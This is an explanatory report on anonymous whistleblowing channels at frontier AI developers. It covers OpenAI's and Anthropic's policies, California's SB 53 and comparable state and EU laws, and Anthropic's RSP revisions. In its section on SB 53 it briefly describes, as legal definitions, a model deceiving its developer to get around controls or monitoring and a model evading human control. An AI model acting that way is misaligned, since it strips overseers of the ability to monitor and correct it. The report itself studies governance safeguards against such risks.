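# Anonymous Noncompliance Reporting Channels at Frontier AI Developers

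## What an internal reporting channel is and how AI developers came to have them

An internal reporting channel is a company's designated way for staff to raise concerns about its conduct. It has a named recipient and a procedure for handling reports. Such channels are common in other industries. By May 2024, two well-documented examples were running at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had its Integrity Line, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a channel of its own. Both accept anonymous reports.

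Many of the concerns are about noncompliance, which means conduct by the developer that breaks the law or its own safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, so for most of the frameworks' short history a developer could break its own without breaking any law.

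Suppose an engineer believes that her company released a model without a test that its safety framework requires. She has looked for the results and cannot find them. She may be wrong, because another team may have run the test under a different name or an executive may have approved a substitute.

The obvious first step is to ask her manager, who might clear the matter up quickly but might also be the person who decided to skip the test. She can raise it in a meeting or a company chat, where colleagues who know more can correct her, but everyone will see who asked. She can also use the reporting channel. Outside the company, she can go to a regulator, if one has authority over the matter, or to the press, though talking to a journalist probably breaches her confidentiality agreement.

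Most whistleblowers seem to raise their concerns internally first. James Ball, a reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) that they usually raise a concern informally, more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach the media or legislators. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that in 75% of successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021, the insider had first reported internally. Both sources cover only people who eventually went outside their company. They leave out anyone who stopped because their employer fixed the problem, so the true share who start internally is, if anything, higher.

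An anonymous channel lets the engineer report the missing test, without giving her name, to someone who can check on it. This probably matters most to a person who only has a suspicion, because she has to weigh both the chance of being wrong and the chance of retaliation, whereas someone with proof may be willing to sign a report. Retaliation is adverse treatment for raising a concern. It includes dismissal and less obvious treatment, such as a stalled promotion.

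The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows and promises to restrict who else finds out. That promise has limits. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) offers confidentiality "to the extent possible", because somebody has to review the issue. Anonymous reporters do not need such a promise, but the investigator may have no way to ask them follow-up questions, and the report's details may still identify its author if only a few people knew about the issue.

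### Why insiders matter

Outsiders can probe a model once a company has released it, but they cannot see whether the company ran the tests it said it would run, how well it guards the model against theft, or what its staff do with the model in the months before release. Ball argues in Transformer that dangers may arise from models a developer uses only internally, in which case its employees are almost the only witnesses. *Call on AI Companies*, from the organizers of a 2025 campaign, similarly argues that employees are often the first people, and potentially the only ones, able to notice a safety shortcut.

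A real case was fairly similar to the engineer's. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US senator Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its testing of the model GPT-4o to meet the company's self-imposed launch date in May 2024. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. Their complaint was more about haste than about one missing test. The public learned of it in July, two months after the launch, because employees talked. An outside tester with access to the finished model could not have told how many days the safety team had been given.

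Companies have reasons to limit what staff tell outsiders. Ball grants that executives rightly fear losing trade secrets to people who call themselves whistleblowers. An internal channel can suit both sides because staff can raise concerns while the information stays inside the company. But the company receiving the report is also its subject, and the events of 2024 were largely about whether staff could trust it in that role.

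### The first commitments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force from 19 September 2023, committed the company to set up a policy for reporting breaches of its commitments "as part of reaching ASL-3" (Anthropic, 2023). Staff would be able to give feedback anonymously, and the reports would follow "an appropriate reporting chain". This commitment, the last of eight procedural ones, was two sentences long and did not say who would receive the reports. ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, was Anthropic's label for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves, and for the safeguards such models would need. The deadline for the reporting policy therefore depended on model capability rather than a date. The preceding commitment created a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an executive who would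 see that the company carried out the RSP and would report to the board each quarter.

In May 2024, shortly before a government summit on AI in Seoul, Anthropic announced that it had recently adopted the reporting policy and that employees could send anonymous concerns to the RSO. This was about a year ahead of its own deadline, the activation of its ASL-3 safeguards, which happened in May 2025 according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The text of the reporting policy stayed private for another nineteen months.

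OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a 24-hour service for employees who would rather not go through their manager, human resources, Compliance or Legal. Within weeks of the launch, the company was in a public dispute over what its former employees were allowed to say.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The dispute was over nondisclosure terms, which forbid revealing confidential information, and non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism even if it reveals nothing confidential. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's departing employees faced both. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's report that the agreement barred them from criticizing the company for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it.

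The terms had force because the agreements put at risk a former employee's vested equity, meaning shares already earned by working at the company. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and called himself "genuinely embarrassed".

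On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms also bound the company, and said it would drop the language from future exit paperwork.

OpenAI's claim that it never enforced the provision may well be true, but it settles little, because a threat to people's equity can keep them quiet without ever being enforced. Anthropic later promised, in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from May 2025, not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promised that no such clause would forbid anyone from disclosing that the clause exists.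 Piper had reported a ban of this kind at OpenAI.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by hindering a vested economic benefit.
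2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators, and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public as well as with those same recipients, so long as they protect trade secrets.
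4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The second principle asked for much more than a hotline, which OpenAI already had. When Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported on the letter, the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline". The signatories wanted a process that was open to former employees and reached the board, regulators and an outside body. A line that ends with the company's own compliance or legal staff does not meet that description, however well it hides the caller's identity. The signatories also wanted the process to be "verifiably" anonymous. They did not define the term, but the natural reading is that a person making a report should be able to check that the company cannot identify them.

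They argued this was needed because ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The engineer with the missing test was in this position in 2024, since her company had broken a promise but in most places no law made that an offence. Confidentiality agreements also prevented staff from complaining to anyone except the companies that might be failing to act. Lawrence Lessig, the group's unpaid lawyer, called employees "an important line of safety defense" in remarks that Time repeated, and said that this defense would be lost if they feared retribution.

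In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should take their concerns there first. Until then, staff should remain free to go to the public. This gave companies a reason to build a good channel, since staff would then bring concerns to them before going public, but it left open who would judge whether a channel was adequate.

Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any developer to sign openly. Two months after the Integrity Line opened, none of the current OpenAI employees who signed was willing to criticize the company publicly, though the sample is small and people have many reasons for staying out of the news.

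### The complaint to the SEC

Between May and July, the argument shifted from criticism in public to whether OpenAI's staff could speak to the government. ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024) that whistleblowers had filed a complaint asking the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted workers from speaking out about the risks of its technology. A letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, urged the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators.

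According to Transformer, the concern was that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures. KKC, a law firm that publicized the complaint, called the contracts illegal in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), though the firm represents whistleblowers and was arguing their side. In a letter of 1 August, Grassley asked OpenAI how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had permitted each disclosure.

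### Publication, a statute and the revisions of 2026

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, and according to AIWI it was the first frontier developer to publish an internal whistleblowing policy. Ball wondered in Transformer how much of the document was public relations, given that it came after the dispute over the agreements. A company that publishes a policy to repair its reputation may still be bound by it.

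In late September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Anthropic openly supported. A year earlier, he had vetoed a similar bill, SB 1047, that AI companies had largely opposed. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, so the law now requires part of what OpenAI and Anthropic had offered voluntarily.

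Anthropic published its own policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the RSP and leaves other misconduct to separate policies that the company had not made public. AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems fair about scandal but is generous about regulators, because SB 53 was weeks away from taking effect and Anthropic, having backed the bill, knew what was in it.

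Both companies soon revised their texts. On 12 January 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its policy that deals with potential misconduct and AI safety concerns under separate headings. On 24 February, Anthropic replaced its whole framework with version 3.0 of the RSP. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July update of the new framework, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and describes many of its safety targets as public goals and "not hard commitments". An employee can report a broken commitment, but it is less clear what she could report when the company falls short of a goal. The same update keeps the anonymous process and gives staff a choice of recipients, whereas reports through the 2024 channel went to the RSO.

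## What California's SB 53 and other laws require of the channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the channel requirement in a single subdivision of the state's Labor Code, section 1107.1(e). A large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. The company must update the reporter every month and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. How much this requires depends on the Act's definitions, and a few important terms are undefined.

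### Which companies must provide a channel

The Act defines a large frontier developer as a company that exceeds two thresholds. It has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that exceeds only the computing threshold does not have to run a channel, but it still may not retaliate against covered staff or silence them by contract.

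SB 53 did not create a register of large frontier developers, so outsiders have had to work out which companies qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI as the only one publicly known on 26 January 2026 and said Elon Musk's xAI met only the computing threshold. That account is now out of date. It was doubtful even then, because Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) had reported in December that Anthropic had explained how it would comply with the Act, which a company outside the law would have little reason to do. Illinois later adopted the same two thresholds, and the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the companies above them as developers of models "such as ChatGPT and Claude".

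SB 53 almost certainly covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta earn far more than $500 million a year, so only the computing threshold could exclude them. For xAI, the revenue of its affiliates counts too. Coverage should be easier to determine from January 2027, when New York and Illinois will begin requiring large frontier developers to file disclosure statements. Both states will publish lists of the companies that have filed, under New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

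### Who may use it and what they may report

The company must open the process to its covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without authorization, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
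- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

SB 53 also has a narrower version of this list for the incidents that companies must report to the state. In that version, a theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury, whereas in the Labor Code property loss is enough. The difference may be a drafting accident, but it affects who can use the channel. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of stolen weights. A court may have to decide between that reading, under which a substantial share of a developer's staff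 qualifies, and a narrow one, under which perhaps only part of the safety team does.

A covered employee can use the channel to report that a catastrophic risk from the company's work has put people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

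- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information already publicly available in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combinations of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

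Few employees could show that a worrying model meets this standard, because they would have to estimate both how large a future harm would be and how it would happen. A risk of 49 deaths falls short, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. A risk of several hundred deaths might also fall short if they would occur in separate incidents, and so might the risk of a large cyberattack in which a person directs the model.

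The channel must also accept reports that the company has violated SB 53's transparency requirements, and this provision is probably more useful to the engineer with the missing test. Under those requirements, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the company promised the test in its framework, skipping it violates California law, and she can report the violation without estimating how many people might die.

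This closes much of the gap that the Right to Warn signatories complained about in 2024. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 also noticed the gap. It suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 does some of that, and it also makes breaches of the published policy breaches of the law.

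This helps her only to a point. The duty applies to the framework the company publishes under the Act, which may be a different document from its older voluntary policy. It also helps her less where the framework sets goals instead of commitments, as Anthropic's current RSP often does. A company that wants fewer reportable violations can write a vaguer framework.

Section 1107.1(e) lets the engineer use the channel without proof if she believes in good faith, meaning honestly, that her information points to a danger or a violation. The Act's protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter standard, so she could be entitled to use the channel and still have no claim under that protection if the company identified and punished her.

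### What the company must do with a report

The monthly update must cover the status of the company's investigation and the actions it has taken in response. SB 53 does not explain how a company can update an anonymous reporter. In practice, the company needs a two-way channel, so a paper suggestion box or a one-way web form would not be enough on its own. The reporter might file through a website or telephone service, receive a case number and password, and return later to read the company's messages. The company could perhaps post updates where all covered employees can see them, but that would disclose the report to the people it may be about.

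A two-way mailbox also lets an investigator ask questions. If the engineer doesn't specify which model version she means, the company can ask her instead of closing the case.

The Act is much less specific about the investigation itself. It does not directly require one, although the duty to report on an investigation's status seems to presuppose it. It also sets no deadline for starting or finishing an investigation and does not state when the monthly updates may stop. A company could apparently tell the person who made the report every month for a year that it was still reviewing the matter without violating the subdivision.

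The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly sharing the most important feature of the channel, because it lets the board see employees' concerns and check how the channel is working. That seems right, since a compliance team that suppresses a report would know that directors should see the report and the response within three months. The requirement also partly provides the process that the Right to Warn letter asked for.

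The company must also share the reports with its officers, the executives whose decisions a safety report is most likely to criticize. But if a covered employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, SB 53 does not require the company to share the report with that officer or director.

The exception removes the company's obligation to show the accused executive the report, but it does not forbid the company to do so. It also applies only to the quarterly sharing, so it does not prevent the accused executive from receiving reports or running the investigation. The executive's subordinates may still see everything. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which requires a similar channel, partly fixes these problems by forbidding a company to share a report, or any update on it, with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

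California's remaining safeguard is the word "reasonable", which SB 53 does not define. The Institute for Law & AI worries about channels run by a company's in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. SB 53 does not rule out either arrangement. It does not require an independent recipient or a confidentiality policy, and it does not explicitly bar the company from trying to identify the reporter.

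A court could still find such a channel unreasonable. The Act requires courts to construe it liberally to serve its purposes, and a process that sends every complaint about the chief executive to the chief executive hardly seems reasonable. But an employee deciding whether to file a report can't be sure a court would rule that way.

Developers must at least tell staff about these rights. A developer can either display a notice at its workplaces and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure the employee acknowledges it.

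### What happens if a company does not comply

The $1 million penalty in SB 53 does not, on its face, apply to the channel. California's attorney general can seek up to that amount per violation when a large frontier developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework;
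- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

These duties are all in the state's Business and Professions Code. The duty to provide a channel is in the Labor Code, and the penalty provision does not mention it.

The Institute for Law & AI puts the fine for violating California's whistleblower protections at up to $10,000 per violation. That is at most 0.002% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a channel. It is unclear whether the fine would apply to a company that had no channel, because the provision the institute cites is in California's general whistleblower law and section 1107.1 does not repeat it.

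A private lawsuit may be a better remedy. Section 1107.1 lets a court award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins an action "for a violation of this section", and allows injunctions. The wording seems broad enough to let a covered employee ask a court to order the company to set up a channel or send an overdue update. But someone who had reported anonymously would probably have to give up that anonymity to sue, so the remedy is least attractive to the people the channel is for.

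Neglecting a reporting channel may also expose a company to the $1 million penalty indirectly, though this is an inference from the wording of the Act and a court might reject it. The framework must describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out its safety processes, and a reporting channel is a natural example. If a company writes in its framework that it investigates every anonymous report and sends the findings to the board, but then leaves reports unread, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the penalty covers that failure. If it also claimed publicly to be following the framework, that statement could be a separate violation, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

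The company could reasonably argue that describing an approach is different from promising a result, or that a channel open to every kind of complaint is not really part of a framework for catastrophic risks. The argument for liability is therefore strongest when the framework describes the procedure in detail and presents it as a commitment. It is weak if the framework mentions the channel only in passing, and it fails if the whistleblowing policy is in a separate document that the framework does not incorporate. Unfortunately, this gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework's description of the channel short.

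The state may also have trouble finding out that a channel is failing. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office itself has reviewed, but SB 53 does not require companies to disclose how many reports their internal channels receive.

### How late amendments narrowed the bill

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have reached more people and more companies. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the bill was weakened by an amendment when it emerged from committee on 29 August 2025, and legislators had weakened it again by 5 September. In the same article, a spokesman for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, attributes the changes to discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

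The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in its analysis of 11 September. Several of them affect the channel:

- The revenue threshold for a large frontier developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies need a channel.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. The committee noted that this leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.
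- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- A requirement for independent audits from 2030 disappeared.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final amendment narrowed this to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that companies feared a flood of unfair disclosures and the loss of trade secrets if too many people had protection. That concern is reasonable for disclosures to outsiders, but it is a poor reason to restrict an internal channel, where the information stays with the company.

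In a joint letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that existing whistleblower law was sufficient. They also objected that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" are inherently subjective, since researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. That objection is reasonable for reports of catastrophic danger, but much weaker for a report that the company skipped a test it had promised in writing.

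The Act's list of critical safety incidents determines which employees are protected. Those employees may report a danger from a foreseeable risk, which by definition has not yet caused the harm, or a violation of the Act, which need not involve any harm. Winshell seems to confuse these two parts of the Act, and goes too far in writing that the amendments protect reports of only four kinds of incident, three of which require that someone has already suffered injury or death.

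### Other laws that require a channel

Illinois copied California's channel almost word for word. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both states' laws require an anonymous process, monthly updates, and quarterly sharing of the disclosures and responses themselves rather than summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly presents these requirements as going beyond California's and describes the quarterly reports as summaries.

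Enforcement is, if anything, weaker in Illinois. The Illinois Act's penalty provision does not list the channel either, and private parties cannot sue under the Act. From 2028 the Act requires annual independent audits, but these check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, and the channel is in a different section. An auditor might still examine the channel if the company described it in its framework, or as part of the required assessment of internal controls. The duty to have a framework also begins only in 2028, so during 2027 an employee could not report a company's breach of its framework as a violation of the Act.

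Connecticut requires large frontier developers that do business in the state to have an anonymous channel by 1 January 2027. The requirement covers only catastrophic dangers, not violations of the law, and the statute's definition of catastrophic risk omits models that evade human control. It also calls for "reasonable" updates instead of monthly ones. Unlike California and Illinois, Connecticut attaches a penalty directly to the channel, up to $1,000 per violation. The attorney general's power to seek a court order is likely to matter more to companies of this size.

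New York does not require a channel. The California committee's September 2025 comparison noted that the RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature, protected whistleblowing employees and contractors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 to align the Act with California's. The amended Act contains neither whistleblower protections nor an internal reporting process. Winshell notes that New York's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law does not give them an anonymous place to report.

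Two older laws also require reporting channels at some AI developers, though neither is specific to AI. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 generally requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. It must also designate an impartial person or department to follow up, which SB 53 does not require. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to reports of breaches of that Act. A Californian developer would mostly encounter these duties through its European subsidiaries.

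The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for employees to submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. This requirement applies to an AI developer only if the developer or its parent company is listed.

| Law | Anonymous channel | What staff can report | Updates to the reporter | Consequence stated for lacking a channel |
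| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Required since January 2026 | Catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act's transparency rules | Monthly | No specific penalty; a private lawsuit is probably possible |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required from January 2027 | Catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act | Monthly | No specific penalty; no private lawsuits under the Act |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Required by January 2027 | Catastrophic danger | "Reasonable" | Up to $1,000 per violation, or a court order |
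| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Channel required; anonymity depends on the member state | Breaches of specified EU law, including the AI Act | Within seven days, then within three months | Depends on the member state |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Required of listed companies | Accounting and auditing concerns | None specified | Possible loss of stock exchange listing |

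The Sarbanes-Oxley rule covers much less than SB 53 and does not require updates to the reporter. It is stronger on independence, because the audit committee responsible for the process must consist of independent directors. An accountant at a listed developer who suspects that the company has misstated its revenue therefore has a legally required process overseen by independent directors. SB 53 does not require that oversight for a safety researcher who reports a suspected skipped test, although directors should see the report at the next quarterly sharing.

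## Which concerns count and who may report them

SB 53 sets a legal minimum for what a channel must accept. Beyond that minimum, OpenAI accepts almost any concern about the safety of its products, whereas Anthropic's published process accepts only reports that the company has broken its RSP. The scope of Anthropic's process therefore depends on how much the RSP requires of the company, which changed a great deal in February 2026.

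### What OpenAI accepts

OpenAI's January 2026 policy sorts concerns into two classes. Misconduct is conduct that breaks the law or a company policy, or that endangers people in the workplace. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The policy's examples include weak safeguards against known misuse, gaps in the launch process, and biased or misleading output.

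OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an AI Safety Concern, but Misconduct includes "intentional violations" of its policies on safe AI development. A skipped test could therefore fall into either class, depending on why the company skipped it. The engineer who can't find the test results probably can't tell which class applies, because it would take an investigation to learn whether a manager deliberately dropped the test or forgot it. The distinction matters because OpenAI formally investigates Misconduct but only reviews AI Safety Concerns.

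The 2024 version of the policy did not have this problem. In it, OpenAI listed any violation of law or company policy on AI safety, intentional or not, as a reportable example. But it referred complaints about business decisions, including launches, to the teams in charge of them. The 2026 revision improved on this by giving staff a recognized way to object to a launch that breaks no rule. It also moved accidental breaches of the company's own safety policies out of the Misconduct class, which seems like a step backwards.

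SB 53 may partly undo that step. OpenAI's definition of Misconduct requires intent for breaches of company policy but not for breaches of the law. If OpenAI promised the missing test in the framework it publishes under the Act, skipping it is illegal, and the engineer can report it as Misconduct without knowing anyone's motives. She would be wise to mention the Act in her report.

### What Anthropic accepts

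Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows staff to report "potential noncompliance with this policy". The company's separate policies for other violations still do not appear to be public.

An employee with a different kind of safety concern can raise it elsewhere. In its list of voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and a channel for reporting violations of the RSP. It describes only the last as anonymous. In February 2026, the company added a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations, according to its log of RSP updates. The engineer could use this to ask whether the RSP requires the test before accusing anyone of skipping it.

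A noncompliance channel covers only what the policy commits the developer to do. If Anthropic's RSP said "we will run this test before release", skipping the test would be a breach. If it said "we aim to run this test", skipping it would not be a breach, and the channel would have no clear reason to accept a report about it. If it said "all developers should run this test", that would be a recommendation, and Anthropic could skip the test without violating the policy.

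### How version 3.0 changed what counts as a breach

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required specified safeguards once a model reached a specified level of capability. If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any comparably capable model until its security was good enough. An employee who saw that training continue anyway would have had a clear breach to report.

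Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned several such commitments into recommendations or goals:

- The general promise to pause is gone. Anthropic still commits to delay development in some competitive situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Outside those situations, version 3.4 says only that the company "would strongly consider pausing".
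- Version 2.2 required security against theft by state-level attackers once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 moved a similar standard, Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to those.
- Version 2.2 required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 replaced this with a recommendation that all developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.
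- Many plans for better safeguards are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not binding.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of such a goal. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. It expressed "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026. If it had missed the date, an employee could not have reported the miss itself as a breach, but she could have reported a failure to disclose it, because the RSP requires Anthropic to discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports.

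On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, but an employee who believed that the next model had crossed the old threshold could no longer report the lack of a safety case as a breach.

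The RSP's remaining firm requirements mostly concern disclosure and procedure. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that it adds little to the risk competitors already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, must both approve the report. An independent reviewer must examine any report that covers highly capable models and omits important information from its public version. Staff can report a failure to meet any of these requirements. An employee who before 2026 might have reported that a model lacked a required safeguard would now more often have to report that the company had failed to disclose, review or approve the safeguard's absence.

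The existing ASL-3 safeguards are a borderline case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, counts them among the things Anthropic commits to whatever its competitors do. The policy does say that Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" them, but a footnote describes that part of the document as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. The policy also lets Anthropic depart from the safeguards in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. If someone quietly switched off a safeguard, the safest thing to report would be the failure to disclose the change.

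Later updates added some commitments that Anthropic could breach and removed others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve external reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing when it redacts a public Risk Report, but stopped promising the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Version 2.2 had separately promised staff ways to raise any issue related to the policy, including "the overall risk levels of our models", but Version 3.4 has no equivalent promise.

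Many of the remaining duties also depend on Anthropic's own judgment. The company decides whether a model is "highly capable," and the RSO makes judgment calls about what the policy means. An employee who disagrees with such a judgment has a weaker report than one who can point to a missed deadline. She also cannot report a change to the policy as a breach, even if she thinks it is very dangerous, if the board approved the new version after consulting the trust and the company published it on time.

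### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that the highest level on RAND's security scale is "currently not possible".

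A collective action problem underlies these. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably because they thought honesty about constraints was better than promises the company would not keep. They also point out that the old promises included a footnote, in version 2.2, that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent ones.

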